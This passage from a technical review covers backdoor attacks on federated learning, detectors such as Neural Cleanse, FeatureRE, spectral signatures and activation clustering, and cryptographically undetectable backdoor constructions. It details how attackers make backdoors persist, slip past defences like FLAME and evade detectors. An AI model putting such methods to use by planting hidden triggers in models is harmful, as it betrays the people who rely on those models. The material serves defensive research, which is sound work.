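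Whether edge-case backdoors outlast fixed-patch backdoors depends on the dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks under the same conditions. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, the server picked clients at random, and the attack ran without scaling for 300 rounds after the model had converged. Persistence was the number of rounds after the attack stopped during which its success rate stayed above 50%. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, the edge-case attack averaged 92% success in its last 30 rounds and persisted for 198 more. A fixed patch averaged 65% and persisted for 48. On CIFAR-10, the patch averaged 58% and persisted for 263 rounds, while the edge-case attack was already below the threshold, at 47%, when it stopped. *BackFed* describes edge-case backdoors as generally more persistent, but its CIFAR-10 result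 doesn't fit.

In *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), the attacker chooses which weights to change instead of which inputs to use. Suppose a backdoor needs a change of 0.30, which the attacker could make in either of two weights. If honest training pulls the first weight back by 0.03 a round and the second by 0.001, then after ten rounds a change to the first is gone, while 0.29 of a change to the second remains. The attacker therefore estimates which weights honest clients change most and leaves those alone. In the version that *FL-CLEANER* (2025) uses to test a defence, the attacker avoids only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients.

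Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on ten language and image tasks and report that it can double the lifetime of the best earlier backdoors. Dao and colleagues later found that its benefit depends on whether the attacker's clients all train on the same data. If their data differ, each client avoids different weights, so together they change many that honest clients also change. They also found that the original experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which would tend to inflate the result. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) adapted Neurotoxin for a single attacker and found that the attack was less effective with it than without it, though they caution that their version may be worse than the tuned original.

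### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), introduced by Xie and colleagues in 2020, splits the trigger among several clients. Each client trains on images that carry one piece of the trigger and the target label, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. In *FL-CLEANER*'s tests, the trigger is a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, and four clients each get a 5-by-5 piece. Because each client's update contributes only part of the backdoor, it should look less unusual to the server.

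According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), DBA can succeed more often than an attack with a single trigger and is harder to notice. Many later attacks build on it. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives some malicious clients a single piece of the trigger and others a combination of pieces. With four pieces, there are 14 ways to choose one, two or three of them, so the full scheme needs 14 malicious clients.

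Lian and colleagues argue that the evidence for DBA doesn't separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of sending more poisoned updates. That evidence comes from comparing four attackers who each use a piece of the trigger with one attacker who uses all of it, and the four send more poisoned updates than the one. None of the 19 studies of distributed attacks they reviewed compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers.

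They therefore tested three arrangements: one attacker with the whole trigger, four attackers with the whole trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of splitting the trigger. There were 100 clients, and in the main setting the server picked ten at random in each round. They ran every configuration with five random seeds.

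Adding attackers raised the attack success rate for every seed, by an average of 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points in the main experiment, depending on the dataset, the network and when it was measured. Splitting the trigger mostly had a much smaller effect. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger did nearly as well as the whole one when the attack ended, but after 100 rounds of honest training its success rate was 9.6 points lower on one network and 16.5 points lower on another. On some small networks it was up to 56 points lower, but this gap closed when the attackers trained for longer in each round.

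Lian and colleagues also repeated one of DBA's original experiments, in which the attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, the split attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who sent one poisoned update, which reproduces the published advantage. But the same four attackers retained 22.8 points more when each used the whole trigger, and a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of that result. Most of DBA's advantage in this setting therefore comes from the extra poisoned updates.

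Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart, whereas DBA normally places them within a few pixels of each other. The split trigger was 16.6 points ahead of the whole one after 100 honest rounds when its pieces were in the four corners of CIFAR-10 images. It was also ahead on grey versions of the images and on German traffic signs, but by only 2.6 points on the signs. Lian and colleagues added the corner tests and the repeat of DBA's experiment after seeing their main results and call them exploratory. All their tests used patches on small images.

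A model trained on pieces of a trigger learns to respond to a piece on its own, because each poisoned image pairs just one piece with the target label. In such models, the most effective single piece typically succeeded 86% as often as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who tests only the whole trigger could therefore miss a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues examined how 15 attack and defence papers used DBA as a benchmark, and found that none had tested single pieces.

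### Changing only a few layers

Neurotoxin selects individual weights, but an attacker can also select whole layers. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that a few layers carry most of a backdoor. To find them, a malicious client trains one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, both starting from the current shared model. It then replaces the poisoned model's layers one at a time with the clean model's. If the backdoor stops working, the replaced layer was important to it.

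The client submits poisoned values for these layers only. In the setting that worked best, its update is

$$u = v\circ u_{\text{poisoned}} + (1-v)\circ \bar u_{\text{clean}},$$

where $v$ is 1 for the selected layers and 0 elsewhere, $\circ$ multiplies weight by weight, and $\bar u_{\text{clean}}$ is the average update that the attacker's clients get from training on clean data. Most of the update therefore looks like honest work.

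With 10 of 100 clients malicious and plain averaging, this attack had a success rate of 96.7% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. An earlier layer attack reached 84.8%, ordinary patch poisoning 70.5% and DBA 10.9%. When the server used FLAME, a defence that discards outlying updates, limits the size of the rest and adds noise, the new attack still reached 97.0%, while patch poisoning fell to 7.2% and DBA to 3.9%. FLAME accepted 89.5% of the malicious updates but only 58.6% of the honest ones. On a small five-layer network, the new attack's success rate under FLAME was 66%. All these success rates come from the best run of each attack, so typical ones are probably lower.

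The network's design may also affect how well a backdoor survives averaging. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that triggers with detail at many scales survive better in networks where information can take several paths, such as those with shortcuts that skip layers.

### How realistic the attacks are

The experiments differ widely in how many clients the attacker controls and how often those clients take part.

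| Experiment | Malicious clients | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, next-word prediction | from 8 of 83,293 | random, over 100 rounds |
| DBA, original image tests over many rounds | usually described as four | every round of the attack |
| Lian and colleagues, main experiment | 1 or 4 of 100 | random for 200 rounds, or every round for 20 |
| Dao and colleagues | 10% | random, for 300 rounds |
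| Foroughi and colleagues | 10 of 100 | random |

These shares are assumptions, not measurements of deployed systems. Whether 10% is plausible depends on who the clients are. It means one dishonest hospital when ten hospitals train a model together, but 100,000 compromised phones for a keyboard app with a million users. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume only that a system open to thousands or millions of phones cannot keep out every malicious one, which is much easier to accept.

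How often an attacker gets to send an update depends on both the share of clients that are malicious and the number the server picks per round. With eight malicious accounts among 83,293 and 100 clients per round, the server picks one of the eight in about one round in 100. With 10% of 100 clients malicious and ten picked per round, about two thirds of the rounds include an attacker. Several particular clients are much less likely to land in the same round. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, four given attackers all take part together about once in 19,000 rounds. In the original DBA experiments that ran the attack over many rounds, all the attackers took part in every round.

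Dao and colleagues found that DBA was weaker under random client selection than a fixed patch with the same number of pixels and the same share of attackers. Its success rate was 38% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for the patch, and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 65%. They attribute the gap to the loss of synchronised participation, and DBA did become stronger and more durable when they restored it. The gap may also be partly because each poisoned image in DBA carries fewer trigger pixels.

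An attacker who expects only one chance to send an update has to scale it up, which makes it easy to notice unless secure aggregation hides it. Capping the size of each update also hurts this kind of attack much more than one that spreads small updates over many rounds. Rival attackers can also be a problem. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, eight independent attackers each sent one scaled update, ten rounds apart, and each backdoor had almost vanished by the next attacker's turn.

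Many papers don't show how long the backdoor would last. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 report no results for a period after the attack when all participants train honestly. The server's learning rate also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Dao and colleagues found that with a higher rate, the backdoor from a patch attack took hold faster but also faded faster once the attack stopped.

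The most successful attacks in *BackFed* optimise the trigger against the current shared model. One of them, IBA, reached a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on FEMNIST, and was still above 50% on both at the last measurement, 300 rounds after the attack. But on CIFAR-10, such triggers already succeeded up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. They are partly adversarial examples, so the final rate overstates what the poisoned updates contributed. IBA also requires each malicious client to train its trigger generator until the generator reaches a set success rate, which might take longer than a real server would wait.

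Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the code for the attacks. Most attacks added the trigger after the software rescaled the image's pixel values for the network, but someone using the backdoor can alter only the original image. Another optimised attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values that no image can have. Correcting this made the attack much less effective.

Unrealistic triggers can also make attacks look weaker than they are. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, argue that a server's filters can isolate artificial patches more easily than natural features. They used an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to faces and a small blue symbol above stop signs. With roughly 10% to 20% of clients malicious, they report high success rates against plain averaging and four defences, and little loss of accuracy on clean images.

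## How detectors search for backdoors and where they fail

A buyer with a finished classifier doesn't know the trigger but can try to reconstruct it from the model, an approach called trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) bases the search on how much images have to change before the model puts them all in a given class. In a clean model, that change should be large for every class, but in a backdoored model, the change for the target class needs to be no larger than the trigger.

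The defender needs the weights and some clean images $X$. For each label $y_t$, gradient descent looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose value at each pixel (between 0 and 1) sets how far the pattern replaces the image:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\bigl(f(x'),y_t\bigr)+\lambda\|m\|_1,\qquad x'=(1-m)\circ x+m\circ\Delta.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for the label $y_t$, $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the model still labels more than 99% of the images with the pattern as $y_t$.

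This gives one mask size $s_i$ per label. The defender then computes an anomaly index,

$$a_i=\frac{|s_i-\operatorname{med}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{med}_j|s_j-\operatorname{med}(s)|},$$

and flags any label whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index exceeds 2. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the median mask covers 80 pixels and the median distance from that value is 12 pixels. A label with a 20-pixel mask has an index of 3.4, so the defender flags it. A 50-pixel mask has an index of 1.7 and passes.

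Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions all had an index below 2. However, the method also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, and one uninfected label in another model.

The reconstructed pattern can differ considerably from the attacker's, because *Neural Cleanse* finds the smallest pattern that works and a backdoor often responds to patterns other than the one it was trained on. In one face recogniser, the trigger covered 576 pixels and the reconstructed mask only 171. In two models backdoored by a different method, the mask was 6 to 11 times smaller than the trigger and in another part of the image. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, says that gradient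 descent can find triggers partly because the output of a backdoored model often changes slowly around triggered inputs.

### Large triggers, many target labels and single source classes

*Neural Cleanse* assumes that the trigger is small. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged a white square on traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the mask for the backdoor's target label no longer stood out from the others. The limit was about 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, where the masks for clean labels were larger. A warp like the one in *WaNet* is even harder to detect because no fixed pattern reproduces it.

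The outlier rule also assumes that most labels are clean. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had backdoors, the small masks were too common to count as outliers. The search still reconstructed every trigger, so someone inspecting the masks might have noticed the triggers.

A third assumption is that the trigger works on images from every class. An attacker can plant a source-specific backdoor, which makes the model misclassify only images from certain classes, such as stop signs, so no small pattern sends all images to the target label. The defender can instead search every pair of source and target classes, which worked in one test on digits but takes far longer. Searching the face recogniser took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. At the same speed, searching its 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months on one graphics processor. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang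 and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which a source-specific backdoor defeated all existing detectors except one, which needed images with the trigger on them. A defender rarely has such images.

### Searching inside the network

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) searched the network's internal features to find triggers that are not fixed patterns. They observed that some features in a late layer take nearly the same values on most triggered images, whatever else the images show. For the trigger to work on any image, these features must override the others.

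Their method, FeatureRE, splits the model after its last convolutional layer into a part $A$, which turns an image into features, and a part $B$, which turns features into a label. It then trains a second network $F$ to alter clean images and looks for a mask $m$ over the features:

$$\min_{F,m}\;\ell\bigl(B((1-m)\circ A(x)+m\circ t),\,y_t\bigr),$$

where $t$ is the average of the masked features over the altered images. Three constraints keep the search from finding just any change that works. The altered images must resemble the originals, the masked features must vary little from one altered image to the next, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. If overwriting those features sends more than 80% of clean images to $y_t$, FeatureRE flags the model.

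With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE correctly classified 93% of models as clean or backdoored on average, 17 to 35 percentage points more than four earlier inversion methods. The gain came from triggers other than patches. On CIFAR-10 models with ordinary patches, three of the four older methods were right at least 95% of the time. With Nguyen and Tran's input-aware triggers, the same three were right 55% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while FeatureRE was right 95% of the time.

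An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the model so that the trigger's features depend on the rest of the image. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this themselves, detection accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 98% for an ordinary patch attack. But this training also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

In later work, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, described a trigger as a fixed pattern that may become visible only after a reversible transformation $\phi$ of the image:

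$$x'=\phi^{-1}\bigl((1-m)\circ\phi(x)+m\circ\Delta\bigr).$$

If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula from *Neural Cleanse*. *UNICORN* trains two networks to approximate $\phi$ and its inverse, so the search can also cover colour filters and warps. The search also requires the target label to persist when the features outside a small mask come from a different image. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 95.6%.

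That figure measures how well the reconstructed triggers work, not how often the method judges a model correctly. An effective pattern alone doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor, because *Neural Cleanse* also finds patterns for clean labels that work on over 99% of images and differ from backdoor triggers only in size.

### Classifiers that judge whole models

A defender can also train many models, some with backdoors and some without, run them all on the same inputs, and train a classifier as a detector to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested two such detectors against the *WaNet* warp. One, ULP, caught only 1 of 20 backdoored models. The other caught 16 of 20 but also flagged 4 of 20 clean ones. On the same two network designs, FeatureRE caught 17 of 20 backdoored models for one design and 18 of 20 for the other, with no false alarms.

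The defender trains these detectors on examples, so there is little reason to expect them to recognise an attacker's trigger that is unlike any in those examples.

### Inspecting the training data

A defender who holds the training data can look for the poisoned examples themselves. (In federated learning, the server can only filter client updates.) Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, expected a network to represent poisoned examples differently from clean ones with the same label, because the trigger is such a strong clue to that label. Their procedure is as follows:

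1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, take the network's late-layer representation $R(x_i)$ of every example and subtract the average $\bar R$.
3. Find the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix, which is the direction in which the representations vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\bigl((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\bigr)^2$.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones expected, and retrain from scratch.

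Tran and colleagues proved that these scores separate nearly all the poisoned examples from the clean ones if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where the $\mu$'s are the two groups' average representations, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages have to be 7.7$\sigma$ apart. An attack that poisons 0.05% of a training set with ten equal classes, all in one class, poisons about 0.5% of that class, and the required distance grows to about 35$\sigma$. The method can work at shorter distances, but without this guarantee.

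On CIFAR-10, the spectral signature method often removed every poisoned image. In one of the harder cases, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining, the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The method did not work on raw pixels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models of program code.

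Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also compare examples with the same label. They compress the last hidden layer's outputs to ten dimensions and split them into two clusters with $k$-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. Since $k$-means returns two clusters even when there is no poison, the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable method was to retrain without the suspect cluster and classify it with the new model, which mostly gave clean examples their own label and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. A quicker method was to compare the clusters' sizes. With 15% poison, the clusters generally split 85 to 15, whereas clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30.

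Activation clustering correctly identified nearly 100% of examples on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, without any trusted data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade it.

Later tests were much less favourable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10 with altered labels, which reduced the model's accuracy on triggered images to 19.9%. That accuracy was 19.7% after activation clustering and 31.0% after spectral signatures. Spectral signatures did much better against clean-label poison, in one case raising accuracy on triggered images from 41.9% to 85.6%.

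Both methods fail when the network represents poisoned and clean examples similarly. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which class to inspect. The method flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of these were poisoned. A random selection of 135 would include about 17 poisoned images. The poisoned images were apparently closer to the centre of the class than many clean ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), subtle triggers such as a single pixel can also leave too little separation between poisoned and clean examples, although Tran and colleagues removed most of the poison in their single-pixel tests.

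### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector needs an assumption of this kind, because a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to other images then tended to make the trained model classify them as cats. Nothing in such a dataset is clearly wrong, since some cats do wear hats. A trigger can even exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". A detector that flags every feature with this effect would therefore flag the tennis ball, while one that ignores natural-looking features would miss the hat.

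The argument doesn't rule out detection where the defender knows something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin in favour of the given label, on examples with feature $\phi$, when the training set contains exactly $k$ other examples with it. The strength of the feature is how much one more example adds:

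$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

They assume that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed amount, than any other feature found in the same number of examples, $k$. A successful backdoor must be strong at some $k$, because the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned examples but determines the output of a model trained with enough of them.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on that example based on which other examples were in the training half. They then searched for groups of examples that most strongly raised one another's outputs, and removed the 10% of the training set that appeared in such groups most often. Across eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean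 accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption initially failed for one attack with 5% poison. Half of the training set already contained enough poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this, but the researchers diagnosed the problem by looking at the poisoned examples, which a real defender could not identify.

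Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that if the planted trigger isn't the strongest feature, some natural feature would make a better trigger. This is reasonable if the defender only wants a robust model, but it helps less if they want to know whether somebody tampered with the data, since a weaker planted trigger would still be evidence of tampering.

### What detection offers that removal does not

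Detection can provide evidence about the supplier. *Neural Cleanse* gives the bank a suspected target label and a pattern to test. Activation clustering can produce clearer evidence. In the film-review experiment, it isolated 479 reviews labelled negative, many of them full of praise and signed "travelerthehorse". With evidence like this, a bank could reject the classifier and stop buying from Snoogle. If it removed the backdoor without looking for it, it would have no reason to do either. A clean result is weaker evidence about the supplier, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors escape every efficient test.

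Detection also avoids needless changes to clean models. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, FeatureRE caught 75 of 80 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 in 20 clean ones. If a company screened 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and the same rates applied, it would flag about nine backdoored models and 50 clean ones. Applying removal only to the flagged models would leave about 940 clean models at full accuracy, but an average of about 0.6 backdoored models would go into use unchanged. Most of the flagged models would be clean, so the company would need more evidence before accusing a supplier.

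## Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Each detector described so far searches for a particular sign of a backdoor, such as a small pattern or a separate cluster of examples, and an attacker who knows the sign can try to plant a backdoor without it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can evade every efficient detector at once, including those not yet invented. The result holds for any classifier if the detector can only query it, and for certain simple networks even if the detector has all the weights.

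### What a detector has to tell apart

Their definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest training procedure that the user has agreed to. It draws examples from the data and returns a classifier $h$ that answers 1 or −1. Backdoor is what the attacker runs instead, and it returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $\kappa$. Activate uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input with the opposite answer:

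$$\tilde h(\text{Activate}(x;\kappa)) = -\tilde h(x),\qquad \|x-\text{Activate}(x;\kappa)\|\le\gamma.$$

A detector is any algorithm $A$ that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier backdoored. It has to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, a security parameter that the attacker can increase, much like the length of a password. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient $A$,

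$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr|\le \text{negl}(n),$$

where $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. The left side is the detector's advantage, the difference between the rate at which it catches backdoored models and the rate at which it flags honest ones. A detector that catches 90% of these backdoored models must therefore also flag practically 90% of the honest ones.

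A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the inequality holds for detectors that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for detectors that receive all the weights.

Measuring accuracy on held-out data is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy. When the user supplies the training data, white-box undetectability is possible only because training uses random numbers. If Train always produced the same weights from the same data, the user could detect the backdoor by running Train again and comparing the weights.

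Suppose a training algorithm produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A white-box undetectable backdoor for that algorithm would produce classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish them from the robust ones. Nobody could then efficiently certify that a classifier from an untrusted supplier is robust, however good the training algorithm is.

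### A backdoor that opens with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their first construction with a toy version based on a checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The modified network checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. If the result matches the secret bit in every group, the network outputs the sign of one designated number in the input. Otherwise it gives the original network's answer.

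For a randomly chosen secret, an ordinary input passes all the checks with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in a million for $n=20$. An attacker who knows the secret can make any input pass. Suppose there are four groups, the secret bits are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the input gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second and fourth bits don't match, so the attacker changes the sign of one number in each of those groups, then uses the designated number to choose the answer. The attacker never has to change more than $n+1$ numbers.

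The toy version has two flaws. Anyone who inspects the network can read off the secret bits, and anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can work them out. Replacing the checksum with a digital signature fixes both. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but nobody can efficiently sign a new message without the signing key, even after seeing signatures on any number of other messages.

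The attacker treats the input as three parts: a message $w$ that makes up most of it, a bit $y$ for the desired answer, and $n$ bits $\sigma$ in which a signature would fit. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$, signs $w$ and $y$ together, and overwrites $\sigma$ with the signature. At most $n+1$ bits change, and the attacker can place them where they hardly matter, such as in the last digits of a loan amount.

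The original and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference by querying the model would require forging a signature. The full weights do not help anyone find an input with a valid signature, because they contain only the verification key. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nearly all of cryptography requires at least this assumption. The attacker can add the backdoor to any finished classifier without the training data.

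Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor non-replicable because seeing triggered inputs does not help someone without the key make new ones. A customer who buys one cleaned loan application from Snoogle cannot use it to clean another. The formal definition compares two people without the key, only one of whom can request as many triggered inputs as they like. That person must be hardly any better than the other at finding adversarial examples. The definition has to compare them because most classifiers have natural adversarial examples that either person might find.

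The construction isn't white-box undetectable, because someone who reads the weights may well recognise a signature check and wonder what it is for, even though they cannot use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature scheme whose check takes only four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has at least that many. They expect such a network to look more natural but could not prove that it is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one.

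### Tampering only with the random numbers

For their white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues chose a training method in which much of the model is random to begin with. Random Fourier features, a method introduced by Rahimi and Recht in 2007, uses a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The trainer draws every entry of the vectors $g_i$ from a standard normal distribution and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$.

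The attacker follows this procedure but changes the distribution of the $g_i$, and nothing else. The attacker picks a secret vector $\kappa$ with few non-zero entries and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,\kappa\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $\kappa$ to the input. This shifts each cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign. For example, if $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i=0.1$, the feature is $\cos(36°)=0.81$. If $\langle g_i,\kappa\rangle=3.5$, adding $\kappa$ raises 0.1 to 3.6 and the feature becomes −0.81. Since every feature changes sign, so does the weighted sum, whatever the output weights are. The only exceptions are inputs whose sum is so close to zero that small errors matter.

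The vectors $g_i$ lie in thin, evenly spaced bands when projected onto the direction of $\kappa$, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". For an input of 10,000 numbers and a key with 100 non-zero entries, the theorem gives the key a length of 20, so the bands are 1/20 apart and about 40 of them lie within one standard deviation of the centre. The average and variance in this direction are almost the same as for a normal distribution, so methods that look for directions of unusual variance, such as spectral signatures, will not find it.

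Telling the banded vectors from normal ones is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe that finding these vectors is hard, and they already rely on that difficulty for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

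The proof turns any detector into a solver for that problem. Someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could use them as the first layer, train the output weights honestly and give the network to the detector. If the detector did noticeably better than guessing, its answer would indicate whether the vectors were banded. The proof applies to large keys. In the example above, the hidden problem has only 100 dimensions, because the remaining coordinates of each $g_i$ are ordinary random numbers. A sparser key would make the problem smaller and easier.

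Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to replicate. Anyone who has both the original and the triggered version of a single input can subtract one from the other to get the key, so Snoogle's first customer could start selling the same service. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

### Whether the key is worth having

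The 2022 theorem guarantees that the key works and that nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor, but not that the key holder is better than anyone else at changing the classifier's answer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that, for the Fourier construction, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the attacker who planted the backdoor. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

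A likely reason is that Fourier features change very quickly as the input moves. For an honest network, moving an input a distance $r$ reduces the correlation between its old and new features to $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$. At $r=0.5$ that is 0.7%, so the new features are nearly uncorrelated with the old ones and the answer may well change. Moving the input that far in a few random directions would often be enough to find a change, whereas the key in the example has length 20. This doesn't affect the undetectability theorem, but Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that their backdoors need smaller changes than natural adversarial examples seems doubtful for this kind of model.

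Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested whether the construction works in ordinary code, using only two standard Python libraries for numerical work. Their code can draw the banded vectors in two ways. One method draws normal vectors and keeps only those close enough to a half-integer, which approximates the required distribution but discards most of the draws. The other draws from the exact distribution, using a formula they derived. They compared the weights and answers of clean and backdoored models over a range of key sparsities and found no evidence of a detectable difference.

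This shows that planting such a backdoor takes no special cryptographic software. It is much weaker evidence that detection is hard, because a backdoor that evades a set of standard statistical tests might still be detected by another efficient test. Collins and colleagues did not reproduce the reduction from lattice problems, on which the guarantee depends, and their tests used the approximate method by default.

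### A hidden direction in a ReLU network

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketched a white-box undetectable backdoor for a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer is again random and untrained. The classifier computes the features $\max(0,\langle g_i,x\rangle)$, averages them and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold.

Here the attacker picks a secret sparse direction $s$ of length 1 and draws the $g_i$ so that their variance along $s$ is $1+\theta$ instead of 1. Adding $\lambda s$ to an input then spreads out the values $\langle g_i,x\rangle$. Since ReLU sets negative values to zero, a larger spread means a higher average. If the values have standard deviation $\delta$, the average after ReLU is $\delta/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is 0.40 for an input of length 1. With $\theta=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the standard deviation rises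 to about 3 and the average to 1.20. Because the trigger raises the average, the backdoor can only turn a "no" into a "yes".

Detecting the extra variance without knowing $s$ is the sparse PCA problem. It is at least as hard as finding a planted clique, which is a small group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random network. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the group when it is small enough.

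However, much of the backdoor's effect does not require the key. In an honest network, adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to the input raises the average to 0.89, because the input is longer. The classifier is also very crude, since with many features the average is close to 0.40 for every input of length 1. Goldwasser and colleagues present the sketch as an illustration and did not try to optimise it.

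### Deeper networks

Both white-box constructions require knowing the exact distribution of honest weights, which is easy when the weights are untrained random numbers. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, and nobody can write down the resulting distribution. The proofs for deeper networks therefore either change the definition of an honest model or restrict the network.

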